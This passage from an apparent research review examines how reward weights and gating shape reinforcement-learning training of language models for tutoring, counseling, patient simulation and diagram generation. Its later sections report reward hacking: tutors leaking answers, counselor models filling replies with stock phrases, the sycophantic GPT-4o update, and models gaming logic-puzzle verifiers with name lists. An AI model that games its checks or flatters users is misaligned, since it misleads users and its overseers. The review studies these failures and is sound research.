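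The exact size of the bonus mattered little. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% when only correctness was rewarded. One reason is that $\lambda$ affects GRPO's advantages only when a group contains wrong answers, correct long answers and correct short answers.

Gating did not limit brevity to correct answers. After training with TAG, 37% of the 4-billion-parameter model's test answers were both short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. These answers earn no reward, so the model probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on those it couldn't. Brevity reduced accuracy more on Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 62.7% accuracy with TAG and 76.6% with correctness alone. Training with the ordinary sum didn't collapse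 there, and accuracy was between 55% and 62%.

A gate also places no limit on the bonus once every rollout has passed. As a result, a correct answer that is a few tokens over the length limit can be penalized more than a wrong one. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GDPO and groups of eight. If all eight answers are correct and one is slightly too long, that answer gets a combined score of −2.47. In a group with four correct, brief answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87.

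They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward for each. Removing all gated components raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Halving their weights helped mathematics far less. Their method, CONCUR, keeps these components but adjusts their normalized scores within each group, so that a response with a lower main score never gets a higher bonus, and responses with a perfect main score all get the same bonus. This raised mathematics from 41.3 to 48.8 and writing from 62.3 to 68.6. For writing tasks, the main score comes from a judge, so the adjustment makes the other components also follow that judge's errors.

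*What Broke & Why*, a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a gate for an agent that searches for information. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, as a graded anchor:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot (\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty})$$

The multiplier on the other components is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect score. It reduces penalties as well as bonuses, so an agent that gets the answer completely wrong is not penalized for wasteful searches.

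### Choosing the anchor

A developer usually knows which component matters most, but Li, Woo and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the original. The component that moved the model least becomes the anchor. For a copy $\pi_k$ and the original model $\pi_0$, the measure is

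$$D_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[\ln \pi_k(y) - \ln \pi_0(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[\text{length of } y\big]}$$

$D_k$ is the reverse KL divergence per token, measured on responses written by the trained copy. It becomes large when the copy adopts a behavior that the original almost never showed, such as answering every question with the same negative number. For the 4-billion-parameter model, $D_k$ was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Measuring the divergence on the original model's responses instead gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the anchor.

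The procedure chose correctness in every experiment, but it relies on shortcuts being unusual for the original model. Training an already polite chat model on politeness alone would hardly change it, so the procedure could easily choose politeness as the anchor for a booking agent. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with what the developer wants, and that the extra training runs require computing power. Their theory covers only two indicator rewards, and they leave tasks with several main goals, or none that deserves priority, to future work.

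### Conversations without a single main goal

For a booking agent, the final state of the database is a natural anchor. When a task has several essential requirements, multiplying their scores avoids having to choose one as the anchor. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents on τ²-bench, multiplies the scores from whichever of the benchmark's five checks a task requires. The brevity experiment is a reason to leave preferences out of the product, because a correct but wordy conversation would receive no reward if brevity were a factor.

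For consolation or advice, one option is to use the skill that the others depend on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChat*, train a spoken-dialogue model to identify a user's emotion, infer what the user needs and choose a way to help. A judge scores these three steps as $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, each between 0 and 1, and the reasoning reward is

$$R = \alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2\,g_1 + \alpha_3 s_3\,g_1 g_2$$

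where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are 1 if the first and second scores reach a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the $\alpha$ values are fixed weights. A sensible-looking plan therefore earns nothing if the model misread the emotion. But unlike TAG, this makes the early steps a precondition for the final one, so a policy can still collect $\alpha_1 s_1$ without ever helping the user. The total reward also adds a separate score for the spoken reply, which the model can earn even if it fails the first step.

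The reward could also be gated on the user's satisfaction, but the experiments with validation-seeking users show the risk. If a simulated user is pleased only by agreement, an honest reply would earn a reward only when it agreed with the user. Gating on truthfulness would be safer but may have little effect. If nearly every reply passes, the gate rarely blocks anything, and the remaining components trade off against each other as they would in an ordinary sum.

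A developer can also require a response to meet every criterion in a group, without ranking the criteria. In rubric-based training on medical questions, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that combining the same criteria this way made responses more appropriate, while changing their weights or adding a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. Putting all the criteria in a single group worked about as well for appropriateness, but in about two thirds of the rollout groups, every rollout then received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

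## How much results depend on the weights

Training the same model several times and changing only one weight shows directly how much that weight matters. Two such experiments had opposite results. Li, Woo and colleagues' smaller model collapsed into negative answers at every weight they tried, while varying the penalty per question between 0.01 and 0.05 made little difference in *Ask or Answer*. Such sweeps are rare for dialogue. One of the most informative is on tutoring, where the two main parts of the reward conflict.

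### Solve rate against answer leakage

A tutor can raise a student's score by telling the student the answer. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) varied how heavily the reward penalizes this. Their tutor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model played the student.

After a conversation of up to 16 turns about a mathematics problem, the student model attempts the problem eight times. The share of correct attempts is $r_{\text{sol}}$. A judge also reads the conversation four times, twice to check whether the tutor gave too much away and twice to check the style of its messages. If all four verdicts are favorable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The main reward is

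$$R = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

so a rejected conversation loses $\lambda$. In a "hard" variant, every rejected conversation gets $-\lambda$, however well the student does afterward. (Additional rewards cover formatting, message length and ending the conversation.)

The table shows results on 500 new problems. The gain is the percentage-point rise in the student's solve rate from before the conversation to after it. A judge from a different model family decided whether the tutor leaked the solution.

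| Reward | Gain in solve rate | Leaked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard, $\lambda = 1.0$ | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Hard, $\lambda = 1.0$, with thinking | 20.5 | 6.9% |

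Without a penalty, the tutor leaked the solution in nine out of ten conversations. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered the solve rate by about 5 points. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered leakage by another 20 points and the solve rate by about another 10.

At intermediate values, the results don't change smoothly with $\lambda$. The tutor trained with $\lambda = 1.0$ was worse on both measures than the tutors trained with 0.75 and 1.25. This is most likely due to chance differences between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why 1.0 should be a bad value. A developer who had tried only 0.75 and 1.0 might have concluded that a larger penalty causes more leakage.

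An accepted conversation earns at least 0 from this formula and a rejected one at most $1 - \lambda$, so no rejected conversation can outscore an accepted one once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. But if the judge rejects all eight conversations in a group, $\lambda$ cancels out of GRPO's advantages. Training then reinforces the conversations after which the student solved the problem most often, which may well be the ones that leaked the most. The hard variant removes this incentive by giving all eight the same main reward. That may be why it leaked so much less at $\lambda = 1.0$, although one run of each isn't enough to establish this.

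The hard variant also helped students barely more than the untrained tutor did when the tutor couldn't reason privately before each message. Private reasoning raised the hard variant's gain from 12.6 to 20.5, but it lowered the gain from 21.2 to 17.0 with the ordinary reward at $\lambda = 1.5$.

The judges can also miss bad teaching. In one problem, somebody presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9, so the original number was 81 and the right answer is $81^2 = 6{,}561$. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation about this problem as an example of good guidance, but the tutor says that the answer is 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and then congratulates the student for repeating 81.

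### Tutors without a leakage weight

Later tutoring work tries to avoid choosing $\lambda$. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) gives a fixed penalty to any conversation that leaks the answer or contains a factual error. Any other conversation earns the student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement, with an adjustment when the improvement is positive. The developer still has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is mild, a conversation that leaks the answer can score higher than one that has neither fault but leaves the student more confused than before.

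*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight judged dimensions, including accuracy, leakage, guidance and emotional support. A conversation that stops before the tutoring is complete receives no reward on any dimension. Otherwise, the method rounds each dimension's score to one of five levels, normalizes it within the group, much as GDPO does, and averages the results with equal weights.

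Normalizing each dimension's scores before combining them, rather than after, raised the average quality score from 88.6 to 91.0 out of 100 and the score for avoiding leakage from 74.1 to 84.7. The effective weights can therefore matter even when a developer wants every dimension to count equally.

PEARL also penalizes long conversations, but on each dimension a long conversation still outscores a short one from a lower quality level. This mild penalty cut the average conversation from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The average quality score rose from 92.1 to 92.9, although the score for guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6. Normalization probably made the penalty stronger than it looks, because when every conversation in a group reaches the same level on a dimension, their scores differ only by length.

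These scores come from PEARL's own reward model. An outside judge gave the finished tutor 84.2 and the model before training 69.1. In blind comparisons of conversations, experienced teachers preferred PEARL to the untrained model 66% of the time, counting ties as half, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL. The ablation adds whole components one after another, so it doesn't show how a different weighting of the eight dimensions would perform.

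### Simulated patients that copied their prompts

*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to play patients with substance use disorder so that new counselors can practice. The model answers one question at a time and doesn't hold a whole conversation. Its prompt contains a task description, the patient's history, the counselor's question and a psychological feature to express, such as a belief or a way of coping.

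One reward uses the model's attention, the internal values that determine how much each new word draws on each part of the prompt. If $s_F$ and $s_Q$ are the shares of attention on the feature and the question, the main part of this reward is proportional to

$$0.6\,s_F + 0.4\,s_Q + 0.6\,s_F^{0.6}\,s_Q^{0.4}$$

The last term favors attention to both. A second reward, based on length, is −1 for responses of up to 30 words, rises to 0 at 40 words and 1 at 130, and stays at 1 beyond that. Naduvilakandy and colleagues describe it as discouraging both excessive length and brevity, but the formula never penalizes a long response.

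They tried several ways to divide the weight and chose 0.9 for attention and 0.1 for length, which gave the highest harmonic mean of the two rewards. The harmonic mean is a weak test, because a response could earn both rewards and still sound nothing like a patient.

Removing components had a dramatic effect. The table uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that reaches 1 for identical texts.

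| Reward | Overlap with the feature | Overlap with the question | Responses over 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and length | 0.050 | 0.068 | 100% |
| Attention to the feature only | 0.533 | 0.025 | 1.6% |
| Attention to the question only | 0.020 | 0.611 | 5.3% |
| Length only | 0.038 | 0.058 | 100% |

With only one attention reward, the model often copied word for word the part of its prompt that the reward targeted. For example, the "patient" might repeat a question instead of answering it.

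The full reward avoided this, but its results are close to those for length alone. The attention reward had nine tenths of the weight but made little difference to these measures. The length reward, with one tenth, may have had most of the effect, since copying a short question or phrase rarely produces 40 words. Its scores also range widely, from −1 to 1, while the shares of attention may differ little between responses to the same prompt. A run with both attention rewards and no length reward would help test this explanation, but the ablation doesn't include one.

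### Smaller sweeps in conversation

Other dialogue studies mostly found the best results at moderate weights. In *EIBench*, which also trains a model to manage users' emotions, performance improved as the weight on turn-level credit rose to between 10 and 15, then declined at 20. The weights are this large because the turn-level signal is small, and a weight of about 10 makes its effect comparable to the outcome's. Removing the turn-level reward lowered the average score from +22.4 to −4.9. *MICA* (2026), which trains a model for emotional support, found that turn-level advantages worked best with weights of 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

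*Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports results for a smart-home assistant that has to remember its users' preferences. Accuracy was 60.9% with one component's weight set to 0, 62.0% at 0.3, 60.9% at 0.5 and 57.8% at 0.7. Adding the scores for different dimensions, with no veto for a failure, gave 57.3%, so the method of combining scores mattered about as much as the worst choice of weight.

Zhao and colleagues also tested giving the policy extra credit in their customer-service training according to how the user reacts. Compared with the outcome reward alone, this credit raised the average success rate by 2.08 points at a weight of 0.1 and by 4.67 points at a weight of 0.5. Reversing the sign of the credit made the agent much worse. Pairing the agent's messages with the wrong reactions removed the benefit, so the content of the reactions seems to matter.

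### Two sweeps outside dialogue

Two tasks outside conversation show the clearest contrast between a fragile reward and a robust one. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. A program scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it followed the rules of the notation), readability and similarity to a reference diagram, and gave invalid diagrams −1.

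The experiment compared equal weights with three alternatives, each giving 60% of the weight to one score and 20% to each of the other two. Training used a group size of four and the GSPO algorithm, which computes advantages as GRPO does. Before this training, the models in the table had learned from example diagrams. Each cell lists the scores for syntax, readability and similarity, averaged over valid diagrams only.

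| Weights | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Valid Llama diagrams, of 105 | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, first program | 0.869, 0.923, 0.592 | 101 | 0.876, 0.922, 0.584 |
| Equal, second program | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 | 102 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 |
| 60% syntax | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 | 82 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 |
| 60% readability | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 | 82 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 |
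| 60% similarity | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 | 38 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 |

Giving syntax more weight lowered the Llama model's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662 but barely affected the Qwen model. Giving readability or similarity more weight also lowered the Llama model's score on that quality. Rombach and colleagues therefore recommend equal weights as the default. They suggest that when syntax dominates the reward, diagrams in the same group may differ too little in syntax for the model to learn much. They also note that all three scores depend on the same diagram, so a change made to improve one can lower the others.

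The first two rows suggest more caution. Two programs computed mathematically identical rewards, yet the Llama model ended with syntax scores of 0.869 and 0.926. When training skipped the stage with example diagrams, the same two rewards gave 0.839 and 0.664. The 0.664 is almost the same as the 0.662 that Rombach and colleagues attribute to unequal weights, so a similar collapse also happened with equal weights. In that setting, emphasizing similarity gave better scores on all three measures than the equal-weight run that collapsed.

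The study's statistical tests compare two finished models on the same descriptions. They show whether those two models differ, but not whether training again with the same weights would produce the same difference.

The penalty for invalid diagrams also affected the two models very differently. Changing the penalty from −1 to 0 made no significant difference to Llama. Qwen's syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 while its readability rose to 0.964, because the model had come to use one simple template for almost every description.

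In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that results depended much less on the weights. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to plan reports on rare medical cases, using six reward components, each scored from 0 to 1. The components cover valid tool calls, finding the published article about the case, supporting evidence, coverage of the patient's details, image placement and overall quality. All runs used the same starting model, data and training budget.

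| Emphasis | Patient details | Image placement | Recognizing what is new | Report quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 86.30 | 74.12 | 59.08 | 67.23 | 71.68 |
| Equal weights | 85.08 | 73.95 | 58.21 | 66.47 | 70.93 |
| Article and evidence | 84.79 | 72.49 | 60.02 | 66.48 | 70.95 |
| Quality and images | 83.25 | 74.63 | 57.85 | 66.86 | 70.65 |
| No reward for finding the article | 84.26 | 73.91 | 55.78 | 65.37 | 69.83 |

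The first four averages lie within 1.03 points of one another. The weights still had some effect in the expected direction. Emphasizing images gave the best image placement, and emphasizing the article and evidence gave the best recognition of what was new about a case. Removing the reward for finding the article lowered the average more than any change in emphasis did.

Some smaller sweeps also found little effect. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), changing the ratio of two rubric rewards from 5:3 to 3:5 made a difference of at most 1.3%. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), setting each of three coefficients to 1 or 2 changed scores by no more than 0.6 points. However, in *CAREAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to write clinical orders, a ratio of 1:3:6 for format, reasoning and answers beat equal weights by 1.0 to 4.0 points on three datasets.

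### What may separate robust from fragile rewards

None of these studies directly tested why some rewards are more sensitive than others, so the explanations here are inferences. The ratio between the weights can't be the whole reason, because the diagram and case-report studies both used ratios of up to 3:1, as well as scores between 0 and 1 and groups of four. But one component received 60% of the weight in the diagram study, while none received more than 30% in the case-report study.

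Conflict between components probably matters a great deal. Suppose two components have the same spread within a group and a correlation of $\rho$. One developer weights them 3:1 and another weights them 1:3. The correlation between the advantages that the two developers would compute is

$$\frac{3 + 5\rho}{5 + 3\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.8$, the correlation between the two weighted rewards is 0.95, so opposite priorities lead to almost the same training signal. If the components are uncorrelated, it is 0.60, and if $\rho = -0.5$, it is only 0.14. The tutoring reward is probably closest to the last case, because telling the student the answer raises the solve rate but also makes rejection more likely. The case-report components may mostly rise together, since better evidence often leads to a better plan, but Chu and colleagues don't report the correlations.

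Results can also look robust across a sweep of weights partly because some reward components have stopped varying. Chu and colleagues expected their tool-call and image rewards to level off early, which would make the final model less sensitive to the weights on those rewards.

The starting model may explain some of the difference between Llama and Qwen in the diagram study. After learning from examples, Llama produced valid diagrams for 36 of 105 descriptions, and Qwen for 78. If every description were equally difficult, about 58% of Llama's first groups of four would contain at most one valid diagram, compared with 5% of Qwen's. The weights on syntax, readability and similarity have no effect in such groups, because a lone valid diagram gets the same advantage whatever its quality. Early training would then have taught Llama to produce any valid diagram, and chance could have influenced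 which kind it learned to produce. The case-report model, by contrast, had first imitated 3,000 plans by a much larger model, so it may have earned partial credit on most components from the start.

Including a reward component often mattered more than its exact weight. In the tutoring study, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 reduced leakage by 64 points, over three times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1.5. The patient model copied its prompt when the other rewards were missing, and the case-report model did worst without the article reward. A developer with a limited budget may therefore learn more from removing each component in turn than from adjusting the reward weights.

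### One run per setting

Chance affects which replies the policy samples during training and often the order of the data. Researchers can measure its effect by repeating a run with different random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random choices. The tutoring, patient-dialogue, diagram and case-report studies do not report such repeats for their weights. The closest thing to a repeat is Rombach and colleagues' pair of identical rewards, which produced the large unexplained differences. Zhao and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs but ran each weight in their sweep only once.

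The lack of repeated runs casts more doubt on a finding that the weights matter than on a finding that they matter little. If chance typically moved the case-report averages by five points, four runs would rarely land within about one point of each other. The small spread therefore suggests that chance and the weights both had small effects. A large drop in a single run, like the fall in Llama's syntax score, could come from chance or from the weights.

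Published sweeps may also make the chosen weights look better than they are. The default setting performed best in the sweeps by Chu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and in those reported in *CAREAgent* and *Trust Your Memory*. If the developers picked the default after seeing these test results, some of its lead is probably luck.

Many developers publish no sweep of their reward weights, and Narayanan and colleagues did not test the weights for their banking agent. Cost is one likely reason. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues put a full training run at about $400, so testing their six values of $\lambda$ once each would cost about $2,400. Running each value with five seeds would cost about $12,000 for only one weight, one tutor and one simulated student.

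## Reward hacking observed in dialogue training

The simulated patients that copied their prompts were easy to catch, because anyone who read a few replies would notice. Reward hacking is harder to spot when each reply is fluent and looks sensible on its own, so the developer needs a measure of quality that was not used in training. Such a measure revealed the problem in the best-documented dialogue case, but testing did not detect it in the most widely known case, and the model was released to ChatGPT's users.

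### A counselor that kept saying "Okay"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to act as a clinical counselor. In each rollout, the policy read a conversation with a patient and wrote the next reply. The reward was the reply's score from a preference reward model trained on about 30,000 samples of clinical psychologists' preferences. Training lasted 200 steps, and in each step the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations.

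MindEval, a benchmark in which the model holds a ten-turn conversation with each of 50 simulated patients, provided an independent measure of quality. A judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step.

About half of the decline came from one criterion, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. It fell by 0.77, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps. The other four criteria, which cover clinical skill, ethics, assessment and the relationship with the patient, each fell by 0.12 to 0.25.

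The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Baldo and colleagues also listed 20 undesirable patterns, such as asking several questions at once or telling patients what they have realized before they say so. By the end of training, over 90% of replies to new conversations showed at least one of these patterns. The average reply showed more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start.

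In one of their examples, a patient who was asked about pausing before reacting to an irritation answered "Kinda took over". The policy responded with about 200 words, including a recap of the patient's week, three bulleted exercises and two questions. In another, a patient had smiled that day because of an ice cream with his or her wife after a dentist appointment, and the policy asked what the wife was like "on that first date".

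Baldo and colleagues note that a single reply opening with "Okay" does no harm. The problem is that most of the policy's replies open this way, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't compare replies across conversations.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a formula that helps explain how such a habit spreads under GRPO. If a fraction $p$ of rollouts show a behavior and their average advantage is $\bar A$, then in each batch the behavior gains

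$$\Delta\theta = c\,p\,\bar A$$

in log-weight, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose rollouts with the behavior score $g$ standard deviations higher than the rest. Their average advantage is then $(1-p)g$, and that of the rest is $-pg$. Applying the formula to both groups and subtracting gives the change in the behavior's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

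By this measure, a habit in 10% of replies grows nine times as fast as one in 1%, and a habit in half of them grows 25 times as fast. A habit with even a small advantage in the reward can therefore go unnoticed for a while and then quickly spread to most replies. The report compares predictions with the outcomes of 318 training runs. A behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together predicted the result better than frequency alone, so a developer could in principle look for likely habits before training starts.

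### Writing penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the preference reward model but subtracts penalties for bad habits as they appear:

1. Every five training steps, the method samples 32 replies from the previous batch, two from each of 16 groups. It labels each reply according to whether its advantage was positive or negative.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, reads the replies and their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that training is reinforcing and describes each flaw so that a judge could recognize it in a single reply. The flaw has to appear in at least two groups.
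3. A second pass discards any description that overlaps with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list per round.
4. A smaller model judges every training reply against the whole list. It returns 1 for each flaw it finds and 0 for each one it doesn't.
5. The method subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each flaw.
6. When none of the sampled replies show a flaw any more, its penalty leaves the list.

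The reward for reply $y$ to conversation $x$ at step $t$ is therefore

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list of penalties and $h_j$ is the judge's 0 or 1 for penalty $j$. Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks two questions at once, while a plainer reply scores 0.9. After the penalties, the first reply has 0.4 and the second still has 0.9, so the plainer one wins.

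A penalty of 0.5 discourages flaws but doesn't always outweigh the reward they gain. When one reply scores 0.5 higher than another, this kind of reward model predicts a 62% chance that a psychologist would prefer it. A flaw that raises the predicted preference above 62% therefore still increases the total reward. The training algorithm also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the penalty stays the same size in every group.

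The first penalty, added at step 5, was for telling patients what they had realized. Later penalties were for asking several questions at once (step 37), using filler such as "Okay, so" (step 47) and offering menus of options (step 97). The most common habits became much rarer but never disappeared. Less common ones disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties were removed from the list.

Dynalize can respond only to habits that have already begun to spread. Until a penalty explicitly covered openings with "Okay", they increased just as they had without Dynalize. Sampling explains part of the delay. If each reply shows a pattern independently, a pattern found in 1% of replies has about a 4% chance of appearing in two or more of the 16 groups in a given round. The chance is 47% for a pattern found in 5% of replies and 84% for one found in 10%.

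Baldo and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to write short stories, using a reward model based on readers' preferences. With that reward alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The table gives benchmark scores for both tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
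|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

At the last step, the penalties raised the counseling score by 0.43 points. The gain is only 0.11 points over stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint, but early stopping requires a trustworthy benchmark, which many developers of conversational models don't have.

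GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played MindEval's patients and judged the conversations, so its biases could have influenced the result at several points. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. Averaged over the last 50 steps, the advantage of the penalties was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges and 0.45 with GLM 5.2. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, although the patients were still simulated and the ratings came from language models.

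The pattern counts are weaker evidence because training penalized the same 20 patterns, using the same judge. Replies trained with penalties showed fewer than two of the patterns on average, but the example replies still contain some. The answer to "Kinda took over" is now about 30 words long, but it opens with "Got it" and asks two questions.

The penalties also overlap despite the check for duplicates. At least five of the 20 concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for, such as why a technique works. If several of these are active at once, one explanation can lose 0.5 points several times, which might teach the policy to withhold explanations that would help. Baldo and colleagues don't report results for any penalty weight other than 0.5.

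### Longer conversations and a better reward model

In the main experiment, the policy never had to continue from its own replies. Training on longer rollouts might discourage repetition, because the reward model's input would then include a history in which every earlier reply also began with "Okay".

Baldo and colleagues tested this by having the policy write up to four replies per rollout, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as the patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score became the reward for the whole rollout. MindEval scores again improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. Some habits also recurred, including stacked questions and menus of options. The policy also picked up habits suited to a longer conversation, such as closing with a stock question about whether the patient needs anything else.

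One possible reason is that the psychologists' preferences concern which reply should come next. A reward model can learn from them what a good reply looks like without learning how tiresome that reply becomes when it is repeated over several turns. Dynalize kept MindEval scores high in this setting too, but its penalties don't target repetition either. A rollout loses 0.5 for each distinct flaw, so a rollout with four replies that open with "Okay" loses no more than a rollout with one.

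Baldo and colleagues next tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from their training rollouts. In each, the preferred reply had a high score and none of the listed flaws, and the rejected reply to the same conversation had at least one flaw. They added these comparisons to the original 30,000 samples and trained a new reward model.

Training a policy on the new reward model led to reward hacking again, mostly through different habits. One was extreme brevity, with replies such as "Night." that ended a conversation without warmth. Perhaps the new comparisons had led the reward model to penalize long replies too heavily. Stacked questions also came back, even though the new data included examples of them.

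The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 78.48% and 78.61%. This kind of test can't show which new replies a reward model will overrate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where models that check answers can be more accurate than fixed rules on a test set but work worse in training because the policy learns to fool them.

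### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

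OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreement.

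A weighted sum can produce this effect even when the new signal is usually informative. In an invented example, a user plans to quit a job after a quarrel. The primary signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the new signal, a prediction from user feedback, gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If feedback has a weight of 0.5, the frank reply scores higher, 0.95 to 0.90. If it has a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2, even though the primary signal still favors the frank one.

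OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish its weights or compare versions of the model with and without each change. The episode therefore shows that the combination of changes failed, but not how much the feedback signal contributed. The experiments with validation-seeking simulated users are better evidence that rewarding a user's approval can cause sycophancy, because only the mix of users changed between runs.

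OpenAI's tests before release were unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its existing tests of behavior generally gave good results. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. One measure in such trials is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just started using as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to seek approval would be expected to do well.

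Some expert testers warned that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the metrics were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By the Sunday after the release, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change could help if people later regret having been flattered, but it would help less if they stay pleased with bad advice.

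### Answers that satisfy only the checking program

In both cases, the reward came from people's preferences, measured directly or predicted by a model. A program that checks facts doesn't reward flattery or filler, but a policy can still exploit whatever the program doesn't check.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, demonstrated this with logic puzzles rather than dialogue. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains are eastbound. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checking program tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes even though it contains no rule.

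To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues check every answer again after renaming all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that includes "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced such shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR, produced none. Harder puzzles led to more shortcuts, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

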